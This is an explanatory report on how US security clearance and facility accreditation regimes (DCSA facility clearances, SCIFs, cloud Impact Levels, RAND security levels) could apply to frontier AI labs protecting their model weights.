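# Extending government security accreditation to privately owned AI facilities

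## What government security accreditation is and why AI companies are being drawn into it

Government security accreditation is an official decision that a company, building or computer system meets the government's rules for handling protected information. Governments do this because they buy much of their equipment from private firms. A company cannot build a stealth aircraft without seeing secret specifications, so the government first checks that the company can protect them. The United States runs the most extensive system of this kind. Under the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush established by executive order in January 1993, federal agencies set the rules for thousands of private companies that work with government secrets, and federal inspectors check that the companies comply.

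Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have started to join this system. A lab can sell to the intelligence agencies in much the same way as an aircraft maker does. Some officials and researchers also want comparable protection for the labs' own models, since a rival state might steal them. That is harder because the government does not own those models and mostly has not classified them.

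### Classified information and its levels

Classified information is information that an authorized official has marked for protection because its disclosure could harm national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels based on the expected harm from disclosure: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Officials may classify information only if it concerns a subject listed in the order, such as military plans, intelligence sources or cryptology, and is owned by, controlled by, or produced by or for the government. A separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, covers nuclear weapons information.

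Some intelligence needs more protection than its classification level provides, usually because it could reveal a source or a method of collection. This is called sensitive compartmented information, or SCI. SCI is an added restriction rather than a fourth level, so a person with a Top Secret clearance still needs separate approval to see it. The common abbreviation TS/SCI refers to the combination. Agencies also hold a great deal of unclassified material that law or policy requires them to protect, such as technical drawings of military parts. This material is officially called controlled unclassified information.

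### Five approvals

People loosely use "cleared" companies and "certified" facilities to refer to the results of five separate decisions, none of which can substitute for another. For defense contractors, many of these decisions fall to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that clears and inspects most of them.

| Approval | Who decides | What they judge | What the decision permits |
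|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel clearance | A federal agency, after a background investigation | One person's loyalty, finances, foreign ties and conduct | Access to classified information up to a stated level, if the job requires it |
| Facility clearance (FCL) | DCSA, for most contractors | The company as a legal entity: its need for access, owners, senior managers and record | Access for the company, up to a stated level, in order to do classified work |
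| Building accreditation | An accrediting official, usually from an intelligence agency | The walls, doors, locks, alarms and soundproofing of one particular space | Storing, reading and discussing the most sensitive intelligence inside that space |
| Authorization to operate | A senior government official who answers for the risk | The safeguards on one computer system and the risk that remains | Running that system for a stated purpose with stated kinds of data |
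| Certification to a standard, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) | The company itself, a private assessor or Pentagon assessors, depending on the level | Whether the company's networks meet a published list of requirements | Competing for contracts that involve sensitive unclassified information |

A personnel clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information, but they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the particular information. A facility clearance, despite its name, applies to a company rather than a building, and a company can hold one without having anywhere to store classified material. To get one, a company needs a government office or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it.

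The building decision accredits a physical space. The best-known example is the SCIF (pronounced "skiff"), or Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a room or building that meets Intelligence Community Directive 705. The accreditation covers only that space, so a company that moves, even across the street, needs a new accreditation.

No computer system is perfectly secure. An official who signs an authorization to operate has reviewed the system's remaining weaknesses and accepts them on the government's behalf. CMMC instead involves checking a company against a list of requirements, and it does not cover classified information.

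If a lab wants to adapt one of its models, on its own premises, to read intelligence reports marked TS/SCI, it needs four kinds of approval. The engineers need personnel clearances with SCI access, and the company needs a facility clearance at the Top Secret level. The room needs accreditation as a SCIF, and the computers in it need an authorization to operate. A CMMC certificate would not help with any of this, though the same lab might need one to handle sensitive but unclassified maintenance data for the Air Force. The original model can keep running in a commercial data center, and none of the four approvals affects how well the lab guards it there.

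### What a frontier lab holds

Security specialists worry most about the file of model weights, the trained numerical parameters of an AI model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American policy research organization RAND (2024) argued for concentrating on weights. They are the product of the data, algorithmic improvements and computing time that went into training, and the computing time alone cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief would need only the money to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. The developer's restrictions and monitoring would not apply to the stolen copy.

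Weights are also comparatively easy to guard. They run to terabytes, so a security team may notice a large unauthorized copy, and most people who use a model never need to read the file. Algorithms, the techniques that let one lab train a better model than another with the same chips, are harder to guard because an engineer can memorize something like a model's architecture. A later RAND report describes these "algorithmic insights" as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes them much harder to contain.

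AI labs seem to differ most from defense contractors in how they guard against insider threats. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and authorities arrested one of its engineers, who has pleaded not guilty. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers said the episode showed why AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

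A state might also want to protect the data centers, chips and networks on which labs build and run models. An attacker could damage or disable a site as well as steal from it. Physical protection takes the longest to add. Guards and alarms can come later, but walls, cabling and the layout of a server hall are expensive to change once a data center is running.

### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND report also introduced the security-level scale that most discussions of AI security now use. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. They sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and rated how feasible each method was for each category. Each security level is the protection a system needs to withstand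 the matching category of attacker.

Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs. SL2 should stop professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort, but its threat model excludes insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and a lab's disgruntled employees. SL4 covers the standard operations that leading state hacking groups and intelligence services can mount more than a hundred times a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority.

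RAND attached a sample set of safeguards to each level, and the higher sets draw on the government regimes described above. The SL3 set includes the federal requirements for contractors that hold controlled unclassified information and, eventually, the top level of CMMC. SL4 includes the strictest baseline of FedRAMP, the federal program for authorizing cloud services. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the government requires for TS/SCI, with eight independent layers of security, up from two at SL3. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. A first draft of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers the requirements that developers must plan for years ahead, such as those for facility construction.

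RAND's scale ranks defenses by the attacker they should defeat, whereas classification levels rank information by the damage its loss would do. RAND left open which models need which level, and it offered its lists as a calibration tool, expressly not as a standard or compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An official asked to accredit a lab at SL5 would have no settled checklist like the one a SCIF inspector uses.

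### State secrets and private assets

Under the existing regimes, a contractor's security duties come with the classified government information it receives, so a company that receives none has no such duties. A lab develops its model weights with its own money, staff and computing contracts. Unless it trained a version on classified data or built it for the government, the weights will normally fall outside what the 2009 order allows officials to classify. A lab could therefore hold a facility clearance, run a fully compliant SCIF and still keep its weights, its most valuable asset, on a network that no government inspector has a right to see.

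Classified work also depends on restricting access, whereas a commercial model has to be available to customers. RAND assumed that frontier models need to be available online most of the time, and its SL5 rule that weights stay on a completely isolated network makes an exception for production use. Defense contractors can generally recover security costs through the prices of their government contracts. A lab that protects its own weights has to cover the cost itself, and its competitors may choose not to spend the money.

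AI labs currently secure and police themselves (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). Some have sought professional help. OpenAI, for example, has hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes that competitive pressure and uneven practice cast doubt on self-regulation. It also finds that the most obvious alternative, making good security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies, would reach only the developers that want the government's business, and that officials could not make the condition very strict without driving some of them away.

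The gap would narrow in one respect if the government shared classified threat intelligence with AI labs, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose in *AI Security Priorities*. They argue that labs face threats from foreign states that no single company can handle. (Several of them work for firms that sell AI security services.) A lab that received such intelligence would hold state secrets, and at least some of its staff would need clearances, even if it never sold the government anything. But the rules would protect the intelligence, and the model weights would be safer only to the extent that the lab acted on what it learned.

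### Why the question is live

OpenAI has been recruiting for ordinary accreditation work. Its job advertisement *Industrial Security Lead, Washington DC* describes a role helping to build and accredit secure facilities, manage staff clearances and support federal inspections at sites including Washington and San Francisco. Candidates need an active TS/SCI clearance with a polygraph. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements to run commercial models on its classified networks give other labs similar reasons to hire such people.

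The government has also begun to take an interest in what the labs own. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump told defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the country's most advanced AI. The help may include vetting personnel, strengthening data centers and providing technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base ...". Companies can decline this help, so it doesn't bring the defense industry's obligations with it.

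Reuters reported on December 6 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, may require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such work at the agency's request (relayed in Constantin 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). VandeHei found it unclear whether all the labs had complied, and the NSA denies that it is slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. If they did become rules, clearances would govern privately funded research by private employees on mathematics that nobody owns. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

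Proposals like this one raise the question of who would end up controlling frontier AI. Control here provisionally means the power to stop work on a model or shut it down, direct what it does, release it, or sell it or the company that holds it. Different parties can have different parts of this power. In NSPM-11, for example, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change one without federal knowledge and approval. That removes the vendor's power to stop one customer's system but does not affect the rest of its business.

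The release of models is more contested. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on June 2, 2026, provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them more widely. Under the order, the section on this scheme cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. VandeHei reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, but did not attribute any of these actions to a clearance or an accreditation.

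## How a private company gets a facility clearance

A company needs a facility clearance before any of its staff may handle classified information on a contract. The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the regulation that binds cleared contractors (32 CFR Part 117), defines the clearance as a finding that the government can trust an entity with classified information up to a stated level. An entity can be a whole corporation, a subsidiary, a university or a single office. A clearance does not entitle the company to see any particular document. "Access" means the ability and opportunity to learn classified information, so a company may need a clearance because its workers could not avoid overhearing or seeing such information on the job.

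Five parts of the government can grant facility clearances to the companies they oversee: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. In practice most companies deal with the Defense Department's DCSA. According to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts and oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities. The number of companies is smaller, because a large contractor can hold clearances for several sites.

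The Department of Homeland Security also approves companies to receive classified information under a program for protecting critical infrastructure, but that approval does not count as a facility clearance. A lab that received classified warnings about foreign hackers through the program could not use the approval to take on classified work for the Pentagon.

### Someone else has to ask

A company cannot apply for its own clearance, so its sponsor must make the request. Jones notes in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide on a recruitment site for people with clearances, that a contractor cleared only to Secret may sponsor another company for Top Secret. But to give out classified work, a lead contractor needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if it does none of that work itself.

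The sponsor must show a real need for the clearance. It normally sends DCSA a description of the work and the Contract Security Classification Specification (DD Form 254), which sets out the contract's classification level and security requirements. A sponsor can do this before the contract is awarded if bidders must see classified information to prepare their bids. Otherwise, a company can usually bid without a clearance, provided it has one before the classified work starts.

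DCSA turns away many requests at this stage. Jones reports that two of the five most common reasons DCSA gave in a 2022 briefing were that there was no obvious need for classified access and that the bidding stage involved no classified material. DCSA also drops cases in which the contract calls only for background checks, access to a military base or an account on a government computer system. A lab does not qualify just because its engineers need badges to enter the Pentagon. A lab that handles only sensitive unclassified data does not qualify either, and falls under CMMC instead.

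This rule limits how the government could use facility clearances to secure frontier AI. A lab that fears Chinese hackers might welcome government standards and inspectors, but it cannot volunteer for a clearance, and DCSA has no basis for granting one until someone needs to share classified information with the lab. A cleared company also may not use its clearance in advertising, though it may advertise jobs that require personal clearances. So a lab could openly recruit cleared engineers, as OpenAI has, but could not cite its facility clearance to customers as proof that its models are safe from theft.

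### The package and the security agreement

If DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it sends the company a welcome email. The company's documents are then due within 20 calendar days, and its key managers' own clearance applications within 45, according to the roadmap in DCSA's *Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI* (2025).

By day 20 the company must upload its governance documents, a list of key managers, a certificate of its foreign interests and an ownership chart. David Fletcher, in a primer that the law firm Cooley last reviewed in June 2026, advises companies to show the full chain of owners, including every shareholder with 5 percent or more. DCSA wants to see who controls the company at the top of that chain. Foreign influence does not automatically disqualify an applicant, but DCSA will not issue the clearance until it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the risk. Fletcher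 estimates that resolving foreign influence can add six months to a year.

The company also signs the Department of Defense Security Agreement (DD Form 441) with the government, promising to maintain the security controls in the NISPOM and to let the government inspect its compliance. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' written notice, but the company's duties last for as long as it holds classified material. The agreement doesn't commit the government to spend money, and any funding comes through the classified contracts themselves.

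The security agreement covers a company's conduct in general, whichever agency it works for, and each DD Form 254 adds the requirements of one contract. Neither document gives the government authority over the company's unclassified products.

The government charges no fee to process a facility clearance, but the company pays for the staff, training, record-keeping and physical protection that the rules require.

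### The people the clearance depends on

DCSA cannot interview a corporation, so it judges a company largely by the people who control it. Each applicant must name three officials, and all three need personal clearances at the level of the facility clearance:

- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility's operations and can order whatever is necessary to protect classified information.
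- The facility security officer runs the security program from day to day and deals with DCSA. This person must be a US citizen.
- The insider threat program senior official runs the effort to detect employees who might misuse their access, and must also be a US citizen.

One employee may hold more than one of these posts. DCSA (2026) confirmed that the security officer can also run the insider threat program. Related companies can share one official for that program, but each cleared company must appoint the person separately.

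Besides these three, the regulation's category of key managers includes any official who holds a majority of the stock, and anyone with direct or indirect authority to influence the company's management or its classified work. Jones notes that even an investor who never visits the office may count if they can veto board decisions. DCSA then decides which of these people must obtain a clearance. The others need a formal board resolution, in wording the regulation prescribes, excluding them from the classified work. A frontier lab with large investors on its board would have to go through this process for each person.

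The required insider threat program covers only cleared personnel. The eCFR defines an "insider" as a member of the contractor's cleared personnel with authorized access to government or company resources, which excludes a researcher without a clearance, even one who can copy the company's model weights. The program must gather, combine and report signs that a cleared person may harm national security. The definition of an insider threat includes harm to company information only to the extent that the information affects the duty to protect classified information. A lab would be wise to apply the same methods to everyone who works near its weights, but the clearance does not require it.

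### Storing secrets or only seeing them

Many cleared companies keep no classified material on site, and their staff read it only in government offices or at another contractor's plant. DCSA calls these sites non-possessing facilities. Jones reports that GAO found about 5,000 of them, or 40 percent of the program. One DCSA center supervises them remotely.

These companies still need a sponsor, the signed agreement, a security officer and key managers with clearances. They avoid the expense of safes, alarms and isolated computers. A company that wants to store classified documents at its own site must get DCSA to approve its safeguards, in addition to any authorization for its computers or accreditation of a SCIF.

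In the defense authorization act for 2025, Congress created a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems without building their own secure facilities. DCSA announced a technical design for such sites that keeps no data on the premises at a March 2026 meeting, according to the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) published by ISOO, the office that oversees the industrial security program across government. The pilot isn't intended for big labs, but it shows that the government will let organizations do classified work in rooms and on machines they don't own.

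The United Kingdom's Facility Security Clearance, formerly called List X, covers a company that holds material marked Secret or above at a particular site of its own. As in the United States, a company cannot apply without a sponsor that has a contract in view. A British company whose staff see such material only on government premises needs clearances for those people but no Facility Security Clearance, whereas an American company in the same position does need a facility clearance. The British approval is therefore closer to an American facility clearance combined with permission to store classified material at one site.

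### How well the system works

DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 percent of them because something is missing or incomplete, according to its December 2025 newsletter to industry, which Jones cites. The agency named three main causes: ownership charts, answers on the foreign-interest form, and lists of managers that contradict the company's governance documents. Applicants often send a chart of staff and their bosses when DCSA wants a chart of companies and their owners.

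An earlier DCSA memo, effective in March 2023, reported that sponsorship requests went through an average of 1.93 rounds, with a 53 percent rejection rate. Packages for new or higher clearances took an average of 2.5 rounds, with a 70 percent rejection rate, against a target of 15 percent. Jones cautions against reading the later 67 percent as progress, because it combines types of package that the memo counted separately. The memo also introduced a rule that DCSA discontinues any package resubmitted with the same defects, although the sponsorship remains in place.

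Pending facility clearance cases fell to 247 in fiscal 2025, down from 307 and 482 in the two preceding counts, according to DCSA's fiscal 2027 budget request. The agency issued 1,132 clearances that year. Two older budget documents give a figure of 831 but assign it to different years, so any trend in clearances issued is uncertain.

DCSA publishes no average time from sponsorship to clearance and tells applicants that it cannot provide a timeline. Fletcher estimates three to six months if foreign ownership causes no delay. That looks optimistic for a company whose managers have never held clearances. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported that personal clearances for contractors were taking 156 days at Secret and 227 at Top Secret in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, counting only the fastest 90 percent of cases. At that pace, a manager who applies 45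 days after the welcome email would get a Secret clearance between six and seven months after the email, or a Top Secret clearance after about nine months.

Other steps can proceed during that wait. A DCSA briefing for applicants (2023) lists what must still happen after day 45: officials decide on the managers' clearances, DCSA finishes its assessment of the company, the company deals with any foreign influence, and a DCSA representative holds an orientation meeting. DCSA can grant an interim clearance at its sole discretion. Its *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021) is still the official guide for applicants, but Jones warns that the handbook's 14-day grace period for fingerprints no longer applies. A replacement was still in draft in March 2026.

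DCSA (2026) has promised to speed up. Its plan for fiscal 2026 to 2028 sets a target of vetting 90 percent of companies within 14 days of receiving their packages, and the rest within 30 days. The target covers only the company and its foreign ties, so managers would still have to wait for their personal clearances. It also relies on a new computer system, which DCSA promises by the end of fiscal 2027. Jones, citing GAO, gives a date of fiscal 2028 for the part that handles facility clearances.

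A lapse in federal funding can also interrupt clearance processing. During the shutdown, DCSA announced in a special October 31 issue of *Voice of Industry* (2025) that it would begin processing clearances for companies that supported exempt activities, while other applicants had to wait.

The processing record suggests that the government could easily clear the handful of leading AI labs, since they would add little to a load of 1,500 packages. The labs would more likely have trouble with the paperwork. Ownership charts and lists of managers are among the documents that applicants most often get wrong, and a lab with many investors, or a nonprofit in its chain of control, would have more to include in them than a family-owned machine shop.

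### How a clearance ends

A facility clearance lasts as long as the company has a classified contract and still needs access to classified information; it has no expiry date. The company must report changes that could affect the clearance, such as a new owner, a merger or a new senior manager. When the clearance ends, the company returns its classified material to the government office concerned or disposes of it as DCSA instructs.

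According to GAO, DCSA can invalidate a company's clearance as an interim measure if changed circumstances or breaches of the rules affect the company's ability to protect classified information. The company then has a chance to fix the problem, but cannot receive new classified contracts or material in the meantime. Existing work can continue if the contracting office agrees. DCSA can revoke the clearance if the company cannot or will not fix the problem, or has consistently shown that it will not protect classified information.

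DCSA seldom invalidates or revokes a clearance. In fiscal 2025 it invalidated 24, about one for every 500 cleared facilities, and revoked none, according to the budget figures in Jones's guide. GAO found that DCSA recorded 815 security violations in the same year. Contractors reported most of them, and most involved classified data on unclassified systems. The gap between violations and invalidations may reflect leniency, or companies may fix faults quickly because they would lose future work without a clearance. Either way, a lab that reported its own mistakes would be unlikely to lose its clearance over one of them.

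Individuals have a strong right of appeal. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reports to the Pentagon's general counsel, provides due process before the government can deny or revoke a contractor employee's clearance. Its director told the March 2026 meeting that the office had reviewed 1,024 formal statements of the case against an individual in the past year and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong.

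Companies appear to have no comparable independent tribunal to appeal to. During invalidation, a company can correct the fault, argue its case to DCSA and ask its government customers for support. If the problem is that a key manager has lost a clearance, that manager can appeal, and the company's position may depend on the result.

### A lab with one Secret contract

Suppose a Navy office hires a frontier lab to adapt one of the lab's models to sort Secret reports on the condition of warships. This is the lab's first classified contract. Its foreign investors' stakes are too small to cause concern, and the engineers will work in a secured room at the lab.

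The Navy office sponsors the lab and sends DCSA a DD Form 254 specifying the Secret level. The lab names its chief executive as senior management official and hires a security officer who has done the job at a defense contractor and will also run the insider threat program. It uploads its package by day 20. The chief executive has never held a clearance and applies on day 45, so the lab probably waits six months or more unless DCSA grants an interim clearance. The engineers apply for their own Secret clearances. Meanwhile, the lab prepares the room and its computers for separate approval.

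| Part of the lab | Effect of the clearance |
|---|---|
| The legal entity that holds the contract | Follows the NISPOM, accepts inspection of its security program and reports changes in ownership and control |
| Chief executive and security officer | Need Secret clearances |
| Other directors and major investors | Obtain clearances or accept formal exclusion, as DCSA decides |
| Engineers on the Navy project | Need Secret clearances; the lab must report information that casts doubt on their trustworthiness |
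| All other researchers and staff | No clearance needed, but they must stay away from the Navy's material |
| The secured room and its computers | Need approval before Secret data enters them |
| The copy of the model adapted on Secret reports | Probably classified |
| The original weights, training code and commercial data centers | No new protection |
| Training plans, public releases and prices | No government say |

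The adapted copy is the least certain entry. Under the regulation, someone who generates classified information in a new form must mark the result as classified. Weights trained on Secret reports may contain recoverable details from them, so a cautious official would treat the adapted copy as Secret. The original model contains none of the Navy's information, and the lab can keep selling it.

The lab could shrink this footprint further. If its engineers did all the work at a Navy base, the lab would need no secured room, although it would still need the clearance and its chief executive would still have to qualify. It could also give the contract to a subsidiary, whose head could serve as senior management official. Fletcher notes that some companies set up subsidiaries exclusively for government business and design them from the start around the rules for classified work. If DCSA accepted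 the parent's exclusion from classified information, the people who decide what the lab trains and releases might never need clearances.

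## Accrediting buildings, networks and AI data centers

Besides its facility clearance, the lab in the Navy example needed separate approval for its secured room and for the computers inside it. Officials use one set of rules for rooms and another for computers. Neither set fits a frontier training cluster well. Such a cluster can link tens of thousands of chips, which work for weeks or months to produce one file that several states would like to steal.

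### How a room becomes a SCIF

Secret documents can be kept in a less demanding kind of approved room, but sensitive compartmented information (SCI) needs a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). The Intelligence Community's governing directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), usually called ICD 705, forbids anyone to store, process, use or discuss SCI in an unaccredited space. The head of each intelligence agency can accredit SCIFs and can delegate that power to one named person, the accrediting official. The head can also grant waivers from the standards or delegate that power, but not to the accrediting official.

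A companion standard, the Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), sets out the procedure. Planning starts with sponsorship by an accrediting official, so a company is not supposed to build before applying. A site security manager drafts a construction security plan, and the accrediting official approves the design and the plan before work begins. American firms must do the building, using US citizens, permanent residents or people with refugee or similar status, unless the official arranges extra precautions. The manager inspects the work and must report any departure from the plan within three business days.

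The standard has four main technical parts:

- **Perimeter.** The walls, doors, windows, floor and ceiling must form a solid barrier that would show visible signs of a break-in. If staff will discuss SCI inside, the barrier must also keep their voices from carrying.
- **Access.** While people are working inside, a badge and a PIN can control the door. That is not enough for an empty SCIF. Rules also restrict phones and other portable devices.
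- **Alarms.** Sensors must detect any attempt to enter, and a contractor must keep a current certificate for its alarm system from Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing company. Guards generally have 15 minutes to respond if the material is in approved safes and five if it is in the open.
- **Emanations.** Electronic equipment leaks faint signals that a listener outside might be able to interpret. The government's name for the study and control of these leaks is TEMPEST. A certified TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans and may call for shielding, which costs much more to add after construction.

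SAME (2024), the Society of American Military Engineers, describes the TEMPEST specialist as a government employee who gives the final direction on any countermeasures.

Before accrediting the finished space, the official or a deputy inspects it and reviews its checklists, operating procedures and emergency plan. The official may also order a search for hidden listening devices. Under the Intelligence Community's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016), the accreditation letter records what the space may hold and lists any waivers. Officials must re-evaluate each SCIF at least every five years and reaccredit it under current standards after a major modification.

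If a SCIF has no waivers, every other intelligence agency must accept it. This helps explain why the Intelligence Community's *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* requires a company to get a waiver to exceed a standard as well as to fall short of one.

### Costs, build times and shared rooms

The Federation of American Scientists, in *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, describes building a classified facility as a multiyear project that small companies often cannot afford, though it gives no dollar figure. It cites a January 2024 survey of more than 800 companies in which 44 percent ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. Contracting officers in a hurry tend to choose companies that already have a SCIF, which makes it harder for newcomers to justify building one.

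A company can use someone else's SCIF instead. The host and the tenant sign a co-use agreement, which each side's accrediting official or a deputy must approve. The tenant accepts the host's accreditation and normally pays for any changes it needs. Sharing saves construction costs but not much paperwork, because in a contractor's SCIF each contract or proposal needs its own agreement with an end date. The federation proposed a pilot program in which independent companies would run shared classified offices and networks for many tenants. Congress created a similar pilot in the defense authorization act for 2025.

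The Pentagon is also building shared rooms itself. On September 3, 2026, it announced the Secure Space Network, a plan for about 50 mobile SCIFs at military bases, business-assistance centers and other sites across the country. Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors*, point out that users still need a facility clearance. The network would mainly help companies that hold one but have nowhere to store classified material. It is unclear whether users will have to pay. Mobile units do not come pre-approved from the factory, and the intelligence agencies warn in their technical specifications that manufacturers' claims to the contrary may be inaccurate.

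A frontier lab could use a mobile SCIF to hear a classified briefing about foreign hackers or to plan a project with an intelligence agency. It could not train a large model there, because training requires a building with enough power and cooling for the chips, and a separate approval for the computers.

### How a cloud service reaches Impact Level 6

The Pentagon sorts the data it puts in commercial clouds by Impact Level. According to *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, a briefing by the Defense Information Systems Agency, Level 2 covers information approved for public release and some other low-sensitivity data. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, and Level 5 adds national security systems. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. No level covers Top Secret, and customers with data above Secret use cloud services that the intelligence agencies have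 approved separately.

DISA's *Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* (2025) describes two decisions. First, the Pentagon assesses a cloud service and, if it is secure enough to hold military data, gives it a provisional authorization. Then each office that wants to use the service considers its own data and purpose, and its authorizing official decides whether to sign an authorization to operate. The provisional authorization saves offices from repeating the whole assessment, but it does not permit them to start using the service.

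A provisional authorization covers one service, not the company that sells it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has approval at Level 2 for its ordinary eastern and western US regions, at Levels 4 and 5 for its GovCloud region, and at Level 6 for its separate Secret Region. The Secret Region's safeguards don't protect customers on the ordinary service. A Pentagon rule, reproduced by the compliance site ATO Pathways, requires Level 6 data to stay in dedicated cloud infrastructure, in buildings approved for classified processing.

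The requirements also apply to a service's suppliers. DISA gives the example of a software company that runs its product on a second company's cloud, inside a third company's data center. The guide applies to all three, although the company with the Pentagon contract is responsible for full compliance. AI companies often work this way. A lab that offered its model at Level 6 from rented servers would need to be sure that both its own software and the data center's physical security met the requirements.

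### Where a training cluster does not fit

If a lab volunteered to run its main training cluster by these rules, even though the cluster held no government secrets, the server hall could in principle meet the SCIF standards, since it can have solid walls, alarms and shielding. Doing this at scale would be difficult because the building changes constantly. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. The lab would have to clear or escort the technician for every repair, and a major expansion of the hall could require a new accreditation. Running chips also hold the weights in memory and can't be locked in a safe overnight, so the tighter five-minute alarm response would seem appropriate.

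Most labs would start the accreditation process with unsuitable buildings. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that the AI data centers now planned or under construction are not on track to resist advanced state attackers. The companies building them raised their US spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024.

The network is harder still. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses only for training frontier models. Among them was SP 800-53, the federal catalogue of security controls on which DISA's cloud rules also rest. The foundation concluded that the standards work well for the ordinary systems they cover but rest on assumptions that fail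 inside a training cluster:

- Conventional defenses concentrate on traffic that enters and leaves a data center. In training, most of the traffic passes between chips at very high speed, and there is often no point at which a security device could inspect it.
- Each server contains a small management computer that can restart the machine or replace its low-level software. An attacker who took over the network connecting these computers could spread through the whole cluster.
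- Long training runs save regular checkpoints so that work can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the unfinished model, and existing standards say too little about guarding it.
- Monitoring tools may not keep up with the data. Shutting down a suspicious part of the cluster wastes expensive computing time, so operators have a reason to hesitate.
- Standards for commercial data centers rarely ask for enough protection against leaking signals.

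A cluster with a Level 6 authorization would probably share some of these weaknesses, since the authorization starts from the same catalogue of controls. The foundation recommends extending SP 800-53 with requirements specific to AI rather than writing a new standard. Until someone adds them, labs either treat a training cluster like any other data center or invent their own rules.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The first result from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, is Guo and Tomlinson's draft Special Publication 800-239. NIST published it on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. It is still an initial public draft. It covers the computing environment, meaning how people get access to it and how the center manages, processes and stores data.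 It leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff, which make up most of what a SCIF inspector looks at, to a separate effort.

Even within its scope, the draft analyzes threats but sets no threshold that a data center could pass or fail. It recommends logging users' queries, requiring human approval before a model goes into service and building on security features in the hardware. Companies are free to ignore it. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), says the final version may be written into federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. A lab could still keep its own training cluster outside such a contract.

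### What the SL5 draft would require

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is much closer to a checklist. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, released version 0.1 in March 2026. The standard thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA for their help, though they do not necessarily endorse every part. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

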